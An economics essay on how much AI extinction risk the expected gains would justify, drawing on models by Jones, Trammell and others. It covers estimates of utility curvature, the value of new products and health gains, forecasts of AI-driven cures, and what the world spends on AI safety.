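The payment of 87.5 percent is less extreme than it sounds. It leaves people with an eighth of what they would otherwise consume, but at 30 percent growth consumption rises eightfold in about seven years. People would be much poorer than today at first, and would then reach each level of wealth about seven years later than they would have without the payment. Growiec and Prettner use an unrealistic value of life, which distorts their results when utility has a ceiling but matters little here. With log utility, it makes a year of life worth about 11 years of consumption, and using Jones's figure of 6 instead would lower the payment only to 80 percent.

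They also write that even computer scientist Yann LeCun's risk estimate, below 0.01 percent, would justify paying at least 10 percent of consumption a year. This is wrong by their own numbers. The calculation uses a risk of about 2 percent and treats the takeover as certain, but their illustration of LeCun's view puts the chance of a takeover at only 1 percent even if transformative AI arrives. For a total risk of 0.01 percent, their formula gives a payment of at most about 0.2 percent.

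All these payments are also for removing the entire risk with certainty, which no one can offer. Growiec and Prettner conclude that underinvestment in safety is "colossal," but a high willingness to pay cannot establish this without evidence of how much the spending would reduce the risk. Similarly, people would pay a great deal for a cure for every cancer, but how much they should spend on cancer research depends on what the research is likely to find.

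### How much risk a dollar removes

Nobody has measured the effectiveness of safety spending. Jones's 0.01 and his assumption about what a year's GDP could achieve are both guesses that he considers plausible. Researchers can test whether a technique makes a model less likely to deceive its users, but they cannot convert that result into a change in the probability of extinction, because human extinction has never happened and the systems most likely to cause it do not exist yet.

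Small amounts of spending, however, have a very low break-even point. A billion dollars needs to lower the probability of extinction by only one in 3.4 million to be worth spending for Americans alone. Jones's baseline curve implies that the first billion lowers it by about one in 9 million, which is too little. But the curve spreads the effect of spending over trillions of dollars, whereas early research on a neglected problem often finds the easiest improvements. If the first billion lowered a 1 percent risk to 0.9999 percent, it would be worth more than three times its cost. That seems a modest reduction to expect from a year of research, though it would be far too small to detect.

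Some safety methods make AI more useful as well as better behaved, so they may lead companies to deploy powerful systems sooner. Lashkari notes that most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect how AI develops, which makes it hard to treat safety as a separate investment. In *I think we will be ok*, the economist Joshua Gans writes that the only known way to reduce the risk from superintelligent AI is to slow its improvement dramatically. If he is right, the main loss from making AI safer is the benefits people forgo while they wait, which a research budget does not include.

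### What the world spends now

Estimates of actual safety spending are rough. EA Crux Project's *Safety Spending at Scale*, an unsigned wiki page, puts the worldwide total for 2025 at $0.7 billion to $1.25 billion. More than half of that goes to AI companies' own work, including training their products to follow instructions, some of which they would do anyway to attract customers.

Donations have grown quickly since then. The *AI safety funder bulletin* reports that the total listed by one funder, Longview, rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million by June 2026. Another funder, Macroscopic, plans to give $100 million this year. The world may therefore be spending much more in 2026 than in 2025, but even twice the higher estimate would be only $2.5 billion.

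| | Per year |
|---|---|
| Worldwide AI safety spending, 2025 | $0.7–1.25 billion |
| Jones's cautious calculation, spread over ten years | $34 billion |
| A third of 1% of US GDP | $100 billion |
| US private investment in AI, 2025 | $286 billion |
| 1% of US GDP | $310 billion |

The investment figure comes from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones said that the best amount to spend is at least 1 percent of GDP and "way bigger than anything we're spending now." In his August 2025 slides, he concluded more modestly that a third of 1 percent is easy to justify.

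The second half of Jones's statement is much better supported than the first. Even the corrected cautious figure is at least 27 times what the world spent on safety in 2025, and it is based only on American lives. The case for spending 1 percent of GDP is weaker, because it requires either a risk of several percent or spending that is more effective than Jones assumes. That amount would also exceed all private American investment in AI in 2025. Safety researchers could not use that much money soon, so most of it would have to go elsewhere, such as to computing power for testing or compensation for slower development.

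It is also unclear who would pay for safety. Jones told Gilson that AI companies face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each has a reason to keep racing whatever the others do, and he suggests taxing AI chips to fund safety research. Chevalier describes a similar problem for governments. If the United States paid for safety research, other countries could benefit without contributing, and if it slowed its own AI development, she warns, some might take more risks to get ahead. When she wrote in September 2025, Congress and the president had kept money for asteroid defense in the 2026 budget but cut spending on AI risk.

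## Whether extra consumption and new products keep adding to welfare

In Jones's model, 10 percent growth justifies a 35 percent risk of extinction when γ is near 1, but only 4.9 percent when γ = 2. People who agree about everything else can therefore disagree about how much AI risk to accept because they choose different values of γ. They can also disagree about whether a curve fitted to today's products applies to future ones.

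### What work and happiness reveal about γ

A raise increases the pay for each hour of work but reduces how much welfare an extra dollar adds. For someone who lives on their wages, the two effects cancel when γ = 1. A 10 percent raise then lowers the welfare value of an extra dollar by about 9 percent, so an hour's pay adds as much welfare as before. With γ = 2, the same raise lowers that value by about 17 percent. An hour's pay then adds about 9 percent less welfare than before, and people should want to work fewer hours.

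Raj Chetty used this reasoning in *A New Method of Estimating Risk Aversion* (2006). He took estimates from 33 studies of how hours respond to pay and found an average γ of about 1. For γ to exceed 2, raises would have to reduce work more sharply than in any of those studies. This is good evidence against a high γ for ordinary changes in pay, but none of the studies covered workers whose wages rose tenfold.

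Surveys of happiness give a slightly higher figure. *The marginal utility of income* (2008), by Layard, Mayraz and Nickell, used six large surveys covering more than 50 countries to measure how much reported happiness rises with income at different income levels. Its estimates of γ ran from 1.19 to 1.34, with a combined value of 1.26. Matthew Killingsworth's *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year* (2021) collected 1.7 million reports from employed Americans through a smartphone app. Well-being rose roughly in line with the logarithm of income, as it would if γ were 1, and showed no sign of leveling off. His later reanalysis of the data with Daniel Kahneman and Barbara Mellers, *Income and emotional well-being* (2023), found that the unhappiest people did stop gaining at around $100,000.

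These results depend on treating a step from 6 to 7 on a happiness scale as the same improvement as a step from 8 to 9. The surveys also compare richer and poorer people at a single point in time. Some of the satisfaction of being rich may come from being richer than others, and AI that enriched everyone would not provide that part.

### How the value of life rises with income

Economists can also estimate γ from what people pay for safety, because richer people should pay much more for it if γ is high. They measure this with an elasticity, the percentage by which the value of a statistical life rises when income rises by 1 percent.

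In Jones's model, this elasticity follows directly from γ. A year of life is worth u(c)/u′(c) dollars. When consumption rises by 1 percent, the value of an extra dollar, u′(c), falls by γ percent. The welfare of the year, u(c), rises by 1/v(c) percent, which is a sixth of a percent for an average American today. The dollar value of the year therefore rises by the sum of the two:

elasticity = γ + 1/v(c)

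Subtracting 0.17 from a measured elasticity thus gives γ, provided that consumption rises in proportion to income.

The measured elasticities vary widely. The OECD's *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis* recommends that governments use 1, both across countries and over time, so that if the economy grows by 2 percent a year, the value of a life does too. It also suggests testing 0.5 for rich countries and 1.5 for poorer ones. *Income elasticities and global values of a statistical life* estimates 0.5 to 0.7 within the United States and slightly more than 1 elsewhere. *Changes in the Value of Life, 1940–1980* (Costa and Kahn 2004) instead follows the United States over time, with one estimate per decade, and finds 1.5 to 1.7.

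The table converts all this evidence into γ and then applies Jones's formula for a single gamble on 10 percent growth.

| Evidence | Implied γ | Acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|
| Value of life, within the US (elasticity 0.5–0.7) | 0.3–0.5 | Anything short of certainty |
| Value of life, official advice (elasticity 1) | 0.83 | 80% |
| Hours of work | About 1 | 36% |
| Reported happiness | 1.26 | 17% |
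| Value of life, US 1940–1980 (elasticity 1.5–1.7) | 1.3–1.5 | 10–14% |

None of these estimates reaches 2, and most would justify accepting more risk than Jones's cautious cases do. If the officially advised elasticity of 1 always holds, a year of life stays worth six years' consumption however rich people become. In Jones's year-by-year model, people should run an AI with 10 percent growth and a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction until a year of life is worth ten years' consumption. With an elasticity of 1 it never reaches ten, so they should keep running the AI even though extinction becomes almost certain. An elasticity of 1 may be sensible for deciding how much to spend on air quality in 2040 but useless for deciding how much extinction risk to accept. The OECD warns that extrapolation is most uncertain for countries with very low or very high incomes, and a country made ten times richer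 by AI would be far outside its data.

### Why the elasticities disagree

Comparisons between workers probably understate how much the value of life rises with income, for two reasons. A worker's pay in one year includes bonuses and bad luck, whereas decisions about safety depend more on what someone expects to earn over a lifetime. People also misreport their pay in surveys.

Comparisons across decades have the opposite weakness, because the estimated effect of income includes the effects of other changes. Between 1940 and 1980, Americans also became better educated and learned more about dangers at work. Their life expectancy rose, so they lost more years if they died early. Costa and Kahn note that fatal accident rates fell at an unprecedented pace over the period. With only five dates from one country, researchers can do little to separate these causes.

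Differences in income may explain part of the disagreement. Even if γ is the same for everyone, the elasticity should be higher for poorer people, because their v(c) is lower and so 1/v(c) is larger. With log utility, the elasticity is 1.17 at today's average American consumption and 1.48 at a fiftieth of it. International data show a similar pattern. *Income elasticities and global values of a statistical life* finds higher elasticities among poorer populations. *The income elasticity of global values of a statistical life*, a 2018 review of surveys that ask people directly what they would pay, finds broadly the same, though with very mixed methods and results. However, log utility cannot produce an elasticity as low as the American 0.5 to 0.7, or one as high as 1.5 at 1940 incomes.

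The most important question for AI is whether the value of life rises faster than consumption. If it does, societies should become more cautious as they get richer. Hall and Jones, in *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending*, see signs of this in health spending. Americans have spent a growing share of their income on health for half a century, which is what people would choose if extra consumption soon lost its appeal but extra years of life did not. In one example in *Life and Growth*, Jones chose parameters to match several facts about the American economy, including the share of research devoted to health, and got a γ of 2.7. That value would justify a risk of only about 2.4 percent for 10 percent growth. But he also writes that economists need better estimates of whether the value of life rises faster than consumption.

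Another possible explanation for the rise in health spending is that there is now more medical care worth buying. No one in 1900 could buy a heart transplant or an MRI scan, however rich they were. Greenwood and Uysal (2004), in *New Goods and the Transition to a New Economy*, connect the rise in medical spending with the development of such products. If new products explain the rise, the trend is only weak evidence about γ.

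### A society with only horses

The same thought leads to a deeper objection to the ceiling. In *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, the economist Philip Trammell imagines a society called the Golden Horde, whose only consumption good is horses. Its economists would probably find that extra horses add less and less to welfare, and conclude that welfare has an upper limit. Yet a middle-class American today seems better off than a member of the Horde with any number of horses, which suggests that the economists found a real limit, but only on the welfare that horses can provide.

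Trammell thinks middle-class Americans would be better off than the middle class of Genghis Khan's Horde, even if everyone in the Horde had a million horses. The Horde's middle class would then have no more status than the American middle class. One might object that a man with a million horses would enjoy being as powerful as Genghis Khan, but Trammell replies that this confuses consumption with status.

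Economists often treat new products as a problem in measuring inflation. They would ask, for example, how much extra income would compensate someone for having no smartphone, then adjust the price index accordingly. Trammell points out that for some products, no amount of extra income would be enough. A loaf of bread twice as large is different, because anyone could already have bought two of the old loaves. A new product raises the limit on how much welfare people can get from consumption only if no quantity of older goods can replace it.

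Standard growth models exclude this case by assuming that enough of the old goods can always make up for missing new ones. Romer (1993), in *New Goods, Old Theory, and the Welfare Costs of Trade Restrictions*, argues that economists long neglected new goods partly because the mathematics was difficult and partly because of a "deep philosophical resistance" to the idea that genuinely new things can happen at any time.

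Trammell's alternative has two quantities, total consumption C and the range of products N. People spread their spending evenly, so they consume C/N of each product, and total welfare is

U = N × u(C/N)

Here u is an ordinary utility curve with γ above 1. If total consumption C grows while the number of products N stays fixed, people consume more of the same things and welfare approaches a ceiling. Doubling N doubles the ceiling. If C and N both double, people consume as much of each product as before but have twice as many products, so welfare doubles.

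### Does the evidence support Trammell?

Trammell finds some support in how people save and invest. Investors accept much lower returns on bonds than on stocks to avoid risk, as if γ were high, which is part of what economists call the equity premium puzzle. Yet people also save for a future in which they expect to be richer, as if another dollar would still matter a great deal to them then, which implies a low γ. Both behaviors make sense in Trammell's model, because someone who became three times richer tonight would have little new to buy, while someone who became three times richer over 30 years could also buy the products introduced in that time.

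His formula for the interest rate shows how large the effect might be:

interest rate = impatience + γ × (growth of C − growth of N)

Suppose the interest rate is 4 percent, impatience accounts for 2 percentage points of it, and consumption grows by 2 percent a year. An economist who ignores new products would conclude that γ is 1. But the same figures would also fit a γ of 2 if the product range grew by 1 percent a year.

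But Trammell lists two other solutions to the saving puzzle. People may want more money in the future because their neighbors will have more, or because they will have grown used to luxuries. Both explanations predict the same high saving, but with nearly the opposite implication for welfare. If someone needs a smartphone in 2030 only because everyone else has one, or because she has forgotten how to read a map, she has not gained much from its invention. We cannot tell from financial data alone whether new products raise the ceiling on welfare or just keep people wanting more.

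Estimates of the value of life count against his model. In the model, curvature is stronger when people compare incomes at a single date than when they compare incomes decades apart. For any γ of 1 or more, the value of a life should therefore rise faster with income between rich and poor people today than over time. The American estimates show the reverse, with an income elasticity of 0.5 to 0.7 between workers and 1.5 to 1.7 between decades. Both sets of estimates have serious flaws, so this hardly refutes the model, but anyone who cites the saving puzzle in its favor should count this result against it.

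### How a new product can slow GDP

New products also complicate the growth forecasts used in the calculation. Statisticians compute real GDP growth by averaging the growth in the quantity of each good, weighted by its share of spending. Trammell (2025), in *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth*, uses a two-good example to show that this average can give strange results.

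At first people have only the old good, and its output grows by 2 percent a year. The welfare it provides rises with the logarithm of the quantity, so each doubling adds the same amount. When output reaches one unit per person, a breakthrough automates all production and also makes a new good possible. Each unit of the new good adds the same amount of welfare. The two goods cost the same, and for 14 years the economy's capacity grows by 30 percent a year. A second unit of the old good would add less welfare than a unit of the new one, so each person keeps buying one unit of the old good and all the extra capacity goes into the new one. By the end each person has about 66 units of the new good, and the old good accounts for 1/67 of spending.

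After that, output per worker stops growing for the new good, while output of the old good doubles every year. Each doubling halves the old good's price, so people spend as much on it as before and its share of spending stays at 1/67. GDP growth is 100 percent divided by 67, or about 1.5 percent a year, which is slower than before the breakthrough.

If nobody had invented the new good, GDP would be growing by 100 percent a year, but people would be far worse off. After the first 14 years, their welfare is 66 units with the new good, compared with 4.2 if all the capacity had gone into the old good. Each further doubling of the old good adds 0.7 units in either case, so the gap never closes.

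Jess Riedel replied in a comment on the post that this is still basically Baumol's cost disease, in which sectors that improve slowly drag on growth. He argued that the slowdown comes from the shape of the utility function and has little to do with novelty or automation. If the new good had always been available but nobody had wanted it yet, GDP would slow in the same way once people grew rich enough to buy it. Riedel therefore sees no special reason to expect such a slowdown to coincide with AI, and thinks past growth is a reasonable guide.

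Trammell accepted the label but defended his point. Economists who say that Baumol's disease will limit AI's effect on growth usually have in mind some work that only people can do, whereas in his example machines make everything. He also thinks the timing might not be a coincidence, because the technology that automates existing production could also make new kinds of products possible. Riedel doubted this and asked what product would be impossible to make without full automation.

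Riedel is right about the mechanism, but its timing remains open. Trammell would be surprised if this effect outweighed the boost from automation, and he thinks advanced enough AI would much more likely than not eventually push world growth above 10 percent a year. Still, using GDP growth in Jones's formula can mislead, because the formula's growth rate describes a single good called consumption. In Trammell's last phase, someone who used the measured 1.5 percent instead of the usual 2 would reject the technology at any level of risk, even though it had made people's lives many times better.

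### The price at which nobody would buy

To find out whether past inventions raised the ceiling, economists need to know what those inventions were worth. The usual method, which John Hicks proposed in 1940, treats an invention as a price cut. Before a product exists, people buy none of it, just as they would if its price were extremely high. The method finds the lowest price at which demand would fall to zero, and treats the invention as a fall from that price to the actual one. The benefit is the area under the demand curve between the two prices.

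This is difficult because hardly anyone observes demand near zero. Diewert and Feenstra (2022) explain in *Estimating the Benefits of New Products* that with one of the most popular demand curves, some people keep buying at any price, so Hicks's price is infinite, though the area under the curve can still be finite. If a new product takes 10 percent of spending and a 1 percent rise in its price cuts sales by 2 percent, the benefit under this curve is 10 percent of spending. A straight line through the same point, which the economist Jerry Hausman proposed as a cautious lower bound, gives 2.5 percent.

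More data may not settle how much new products add to welfare, because the estimate also depends on the kind of demand curve used. When Diewert and Feenstra fitted two kinds to the same store's sales of frozen juice, one gave benefits from new varieties about six times as large as the other. Economists are therefore unlikely to agree on the benefits of the internet.

### What past inventions were worth

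Greenwood and Kopecky (2007, revised 2011), in *Measuring the Welfare Gain from Personal Computers*, adjusted the usual demand curve so that people stop buying once the price is high enough. They fitted it to American data from 1977, when the first mass-produced personal computers went on sale, to 2004. Adjusted for quality, prices fell by about 25 percent a year over that period, making computers more than 700 times cheaper. By 2004 people spent only 0.6 percent of their budgets on computers, but the estimated benefit was 2 to 3 percent of all consumption, compared with 0.16 percent using Hausman's straight-line demand curve.

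Their paper also reports an estimate for electricity and collects other researchers' figures.

| New product | Benefit, share of consumption |
|---|---|
| Apple-cinnamon Cheerios | 0.002% |
| Minivans | 0.03% |
| Satellite television | 0.04% |
| Personal computers | 2–3% |
| Tea and sugar, by 1850 | 15% |
| The internet | 27% |
| Electricity | 92% |

The internet figure comes from taking one model literally, and the researchers who produced it prefer a smaller estimate based on a straight line. The electricity figure means that losing electricity would have hurt an American in 2006 as much as a 92 percent cut in spending. Greenwood and Kopecky also calculated how much extra income would make up for losing electricity, and found that no amount would. Their result, derived from consumption data, is the same as Trammell's claim about horses.

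The electricity estimate is weaker evidence than it appears. The price data begin in 1929, when electricity's share of spending was already half what it was in 2006, so the model has to extrapolate to how people would behave with almost no electricity. The estimate also assumes that other goods are very poor substitutes for electricity. That is reasonable for refrigerators and televisions, but people without electricity would have gas lamps and iceboxes, and nobody has tested how well a very rich person could live with them.

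The electricity figure does not fit Jones's curve for γ = 2, because that curve implies that life on 8 percent of today's consumption is worse than death. It implies the same about life in the poorest countries. With log utility, losing electricity lowers yearly welfare from 6 to about 3.5, so a society without electricity would be justified in accepting a 42 percent risk of extinction to get it. For personal computers, the acceptable risk would be about 0.3 to 0.5 percent.

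Greenwood and Uysal attempt the same comparison for the whole American economy between 1800 and 2000. In their model, people in 1800 consume only farm goods and one general manufactured good, and new products appear as technology improves. Welfare grows by 1.5 percent a year on one measure and by 10 percent on another.

The two rates measure different things. The lower one is based on how far someone's income in 2000 would have to fall to leave them as badly off as people in 1800, which is to about 1/22 of its level. The higher one is based on how much income people in 1800 would have needed, with only the goods of their own time, to live as well as people in 2000. That rate, 10 percent a year, compounds to a factor of roughly 460 million over two centuries. The model uses logarithmic utility, so there is no limit to the welfare that old goods can provide, but they are such poor substitutes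 for new ones that reaching modern welfare with them takes an enormous amount.

Greenwood and Uysal see no theoretical reason to prefer one measure over the other and say the lower figure is the safest conclusion. They also admit that almost nothing is known about some of the model's parameters, including the one that determines the smallest useful amount of a new good. The higher measure, though, is more relevant to decisions about AI. People today lack the products of the future, as people in 1800 did, and want to know what those products would be worth in goods they already have. If that amount is absurdly large or infinite, Jones's curve cannot represent the gain.

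Recent products have been less dramatic. *New Products* (2025) values them using stock prices. When a listed American company announces a product, the jump in its share price indicates how much profit investors expect, and a model of competition then estimates the effect on customers and rivals. For 2002 to 2021, the benefit was about 0.2 to 0.4 percent of GDP a year, and a small minority of announcements accounted for most of it. The result depends heavily on the model, and other reasonable versions give several times as much. By comparison, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate about 0.6 percent for AI chatbots alone.

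### How much new products could add to the acceptable risk

Putting Jones's curve for γ = 2 into Trammell's model gives a rough estimate of how much new products affect the acceptable risk. If AI doubles consumption without changing the range of products, the acceptable risk is 7.7 percent. If AI also widens the range by a tenth, the acceptable risk doubles to 15.4 percent. The range includes only products that older goods cannot replace, so a new flavor of cereal would not widen it.

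This calculation overstates the value of new products, because it assumes that 10 percent more products would make everything good about life 10 percent better. Some things, such as friendship, do not improve in proportion to the number of products on sale. If half of the maximum welfare came from things that people don't buy, the acceptable risk would be 11 percent.

People would also get new products without AI. Suppose the range of products would otherwise widen by 0.5 percent a year, so that a 10 percent increase is about what 20 years of ordinary invention would add. If AI raises consumption growth from 2 to 10 percent but invention stays at its old pace, the acceptable risk is 5.3 percent, barely above Jones's 4.9. If AI also doubles the pace of invention to 1 percent a year, the acceptable risk rises to 37 percent, or 27 percent if half of the maximum comes from things nobody buys.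 These figures are similar to the 29 percent that Jones gets when AI halves mortality.

An extra half a percentage point of annual growth in the product range therefore matters much more than an extra eight points of growth in consumption. No one has measured how quickly the range grew in the past, let alone forecast how quickly it will grow with AI. Marginal Revolution's *Growth models and new goods* quotes Trammell's complaint that ordinary growth models "arbitrarily understate the welfare benefits of growth." He can correct this in his own model only by assuming a growth rate for the product range, and the acceptable risk depends almost entirely on that assumption.

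## How much longer and healthier AI could make lives, and how soon

Jones gets an acceptable risk of 29 percent by assuming that AI halves mortality and speeds up growth, and Bostrom gets 97 percent by assuming that it stops people from aging. Neither tests whether medicine could achieve these gains. Economists have estimated the value of longer and healthier lives in some detail, but forecasts of how many years AI could add rest on much weaker evidence.

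### What health gains are worth

Murphy and Topel (2006), in *The Value of Health and Longevity*, estimated that a permanent 1 percent cut in American cancer deaths would be worth nearly $500 billion to current and future generations, and that a cure would be worth about $50 trillion.

Murphy and Topel start from a value of a statistical life of $6.3 million for people aged 25 to 55 and work out what each year of life must be worth to produce that total. A year's value includes free time as well as the things people buy, so a retired person's year is worth much more than their pension. The value of a year peaks at over $350,000 around age 50 and falls by more than half by age 80, as health declines. To value a medical advance, they calculate how much it raises a person's chance of being alive at each later age and multiply that by the value of a year at that age. They then discount the results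 and add them up for everyone alive and for people not yet born.

On these numbers, an extra $100 billion for cancer research and treatment would break even if it had only a one-in-five chance of cutting cancer deaths by 1 percent and otherwise achieved nothing.

These values leave out the cost of treatment. Murphy and Topel estimate that Americans' longer lives after 1970 were worth $95 trillion by 2000, but that the growth in medical spending offset 36 percent of that gain. For women over 65, the extra spending exceeded the value of the added years. This comparison doesn't count improvements in quality of life, which they suspect were worth even more than the added years.

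Scott, Ellison and Sinclair (2021), in *The economic value of targeting aging*, used a similar method to value slower aging, assuming a value of a statistical life of $11.5 million. Slowing aging enough to add one year to American life expectancy would be worth $38 trillion, and adding ten years would be worth $367 trillion. The table shows what three kinds of improvement would be worth to a 40-year-old.

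| | First added year | Tenth | Thirtieth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer life, with health declining as it does now | $199,000 | $149,000 | $74,000 |
| Slower aging, so life is both longer and healthier | $334,000 | $286,000 | $190,000 |
| Better health, with no change in length of life | $430,000 | $332,000 | |

A year of good health is worth more than twice as much as an extra year in declining health. Extra years also keep more of their value if people age slowly enough to enjoy them.

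The national totals are rough. An earlier study valued a gain of 2.2 years at $7.1 trillion for Americans over 51, but Scott and colleagues get $21 trillion when they match its main assumptions. Their $38 trillion estimate also looks low compared with their values for individuals. The part that goes to living Americans is about $90,000 per person, while the individual values range from $179,000 at birth to $380,000 at age 80. Older people would gain less than a full year from a slowdown that starts now, which may explain part of the gap.

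These discrepancies matter less for the acceptable risk, which depends on how the years of life gained compare with the years risked. For a 40-year-old, $334,000 is about 3 percent of $11.5 million, so one added year with slower aging would justify a risk of roughly 3 percent. Comparing the years directly gives a similar figure, 2.5 percent, since the person would risk about 40 years to gain one.

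Better health could justify a substantial catastrophic risk even if nobody lived longer. In Scott and colleagues' model, a 40-year-old has 39.5 years left, but declining health makes those years worth only 30.4 years of perfect health. If future years are not discounted, perfect health for the rest of a normal lifespan would therefore justify a risk of up to 23 percent.

### Why one cure makes the next more valuable

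Suppose heart disease and cancer each give people a 50 percent chance of dying before 80, independently, and nothing else kills them before that age. Then 25 percent of people reach 80. Curing either disease raises this to 50 percent, and curing the other as well raises it to 100 percent. The second cure saves twice as many people as the first because the people it saves can no longer die of the disease already cured.

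Murphy and Topel estimate that the fall in American mortality between 1970 and 2000 made further medical progress 18 percent more valuable, partly because more people were still alive to benefit. Treatments for nonfatal illnesses also make life-extending treatments more valuable, because a cure for arthritis makes the extra years from a cancer drug more enjoyable.

This seems to conflict with the table above, where each added year is worth less than the one before. Scott and colleagues explain that each further year requires a larger proportional slowdown in aging and comes later in life. When they measure progress by the slowdown itself instead of by years gained, each additional 1 percent is worth more than the last.

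### Why curing one disease adds so few years

Eliminating cancer would add only about 2.2 years to life expectancy, according to a projection cited in *Extracellular Matrix Dynamics as an Emerging yet Understudied Hallmark of Aging*. Someone saved from cancer at 75 still faces a high and rising risk of heart disease, stroke and dementia.

In Scott and colleagues' model, fitted to American data, the risk of dying doubles about every seven years of age. Halving that risk at every age would therefore give a 40-year-old the remaining life expectancy of a 33-year-old, a gain of about seven years. The other figures in this table come from the same model.

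| Cut in death rates at every age | Years added for a 40-year-old |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1 |
| 20% | 2 |
| 50% | 7 |
| 90% | 23 |
| 98% | 40 |

Cancer causes about a fifth of American deaths, so the figure in the 20 percent row is close to the 2.2 years in the projection. Even medicine that prevented 90 percent of deaths at every age would not double the time a 40-year-old has left.

This is a problem for Jones's estimate, in which halving the risk of dying doubles life expectancy. Halving realistic death rates would justify a catastrophic risk of about 12 percent for a 40-year-old at Jones's 1 percent discount rate, compared with the 25 percent his formula gives when longer lives are the only benefit. The 25 percent is reasonable if life expectancy doubles, but AI would have to nearly eliminate the causes of death or slow aging to achieve that.

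### The forecasts of rapid cures

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei wrote that AI "could cure most major diseases in the next 5–10 years." Amodei runs Anthropic, so he has a commercial interest in optimism about AI, although he calls for slower progress in the same essay.

Amodei's reasoning comes from an earlier essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, which argues that more than half of progress in biology comes from major discoveries made about once a year, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR. He thinks the main constraint is a shortage of talented researchers. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, and many could have been made years earlier. For example, scientists had known about CRISPR in bacteria for about 25 years before anyone realized it could be used for general gene editing.

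In his essay, Amodei imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and runs whole research projects instead of just analyzing data. Because many discoveries don't depend on one another, the copies could pursue them at the same time. He guesses that they would make discoveries at least ten times as fast, which would fit 50 to 100 years of progress into five to ten. He counts those five to ten years from when such AI first exists.

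The forecast includes a 95 percent fall in cancer deaths and a doubling of the human lifespan to 150 years. Amodei calls both consistent with past trends. He notes that cancer death rates have fallen by about 2 percent a year for decades. At that pace, however, a 95 percent fall would take about 150 years, not 100.

The trend in lifespan is a weaker argument. Life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century, from about 40 to 75 by Amodei's figures, but much of the gain came from preventing deaths among infants and children, and that gain can hardly be repeated. According to Murphy and Topel, a 30-year-old American man could expect to live another 34.9 years in 1900 and 46.2 in 2000. Another century of progress at that rate would give him about 11 more years, however quickly it happened. Amodei accepts that doubling lifespans again would take different treatments that slow aging. He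 points out that some drugs already extend the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50 percent.

Bostrom assumes much more than Amodei predicts. In Scott and colleagues' model, an 80-year-old has about a 6 percent chance of dying within a year. Bostrom assumes superintelligence would cut that risk to 0.07 percent, the level for a healthy 20-year-old, and hold it there for centuries. He calls this conservative because AI might also prevent accidents and infections, but that is true only if medicine can stop aging altogether, which he assumes without estimating how likely it is.

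### What slows medicine down

Developing a drug takes about ten years, and Fortune (2025) notes that much of the delay is deliberate, to make sure drugs are safe and effective. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* gives the US drug regulator's figures for each stage:

| Stage | People tested | Length | Share of drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 20–100 | Several months | 70% |
| Phase 2 | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | 33% |
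| Phase 3 | 300–3,000 | 1–4 years | 25–30% |

Multiplying the rates in the last column shows that only about 6 or 7 percent of drugs that enter human trials get through all three phases. If AI designed ten times as many drugs with the same success rate, hospitals would have to run ten times as many trials to test them all. An AI that predicted which drugs would work in people would help much more. Doubling the success rate in Phase 2 alone would produce about twice as many approved drugs from the same number of candidates.

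Amodei thinks trials are slow mainly because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients to detect a benefit. Regulators approved the Covid-19 vaccines, which worked very well, in nine months. But those trials took place in a pandemic, when many unvaccinated volunteers fell ill within weeks. To prevent dementia at 80, people might have to start taking a drug at 60, and no amount of intelligence would let researchers see the result a year later.

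This problem is worst for trials of anti-aging drugs. In Scott and colleagues' model, about nine in every 1,000 people aged 60 die each year. If a drug halved their death rate, a one-year trial with 1,000 people in each group would have about four deaths in the treated group and nine in the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Researchers hope to avoid such long trials by measuring signs of aging in the blood. *Aging rate indicators and the search for anti-aging drugs* suggests giving several drugs to healthy middle-aged people for a year and checking which one produces the same chemical changes as drugs that lengthen the lives of mice. Amodei guesses that reliable measures of this kind may be what the field needs most. With them, researchers could choose drugs for longer trials sooner, but they would still have to confirm that people with better blood results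 live longer.

Laboratory work is also hard to speed up, because cells and animals take time to grow and many experiments depend on the results of earlier ones. For this reason, Amodei doubts that AI could fit a century of progress into a single year.

Approval does not guarantee that patients will get a drug. Amodei is optimistic that they will, because health systems have usually adopted medicines that work. Scott and colleagues warn that if treatments for aging are expensive, unequal access could prevent society from getting their full value.

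### What AI has achieved so far

AI has shown impressive early results in diagnosis. In October 2026, Microsoft researchers published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, an AI system that was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026). *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* describes the test, which uses 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The doctor or AI starts with a short summary and must request each further detail or test result, and the researchers add up the cost of the tests.

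Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83 percent of the hardest cases, compared with 36 percent for physicians who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80 percent and physicians scored 47 percent. The comparison on the hardest cases overstates the AI's advantage, because hospitals would normally send such patients to specialists. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that the study was a simulation and did not measure what happened to patients. Microsoft plans to test the system in a hospital.

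A correct diagnosis saves a life only if a treatment exists and the patient would not otherwise have received it in time. Even if better diagnosis prevented one death in ten at every age, which would be an enormous success, a 40-year-old would gain only about one year of life expectancy.

AI has also sped up the early stages of drug discovery, in some cases from years to months, according to Scientific Computing World. But as of October 2026, US regulators had not fully approved any drug discovered or designed by AI, according to IntuitionLabs, which sells AI services to drug companies.

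Two drugs have come close. One is rentosertib, Insilico Medicine's treatment for a disease that scars the lungs. In a 12-week Phase 2 trial, patients on the highest dose gained an average of 98.4 milliliters of lung capacity, while those on a placebo lost 20.3. A Phase 3 trial with 320 patients began in 2026.

The other drug, zasocitinib, treats the skin disease psoriasis. It outperformed an approved competitor in a Phase 3 trial in June 2026, and AIAIAI.FYI expects a regulatory decision in early 2027. Its developers started around 2016 and relied heavily on physics simulations, so people disagree about whether AI discovered it. If regulators approve it on schedule, its development will have taken about 11 years, at least as long as an ordinary drug's.

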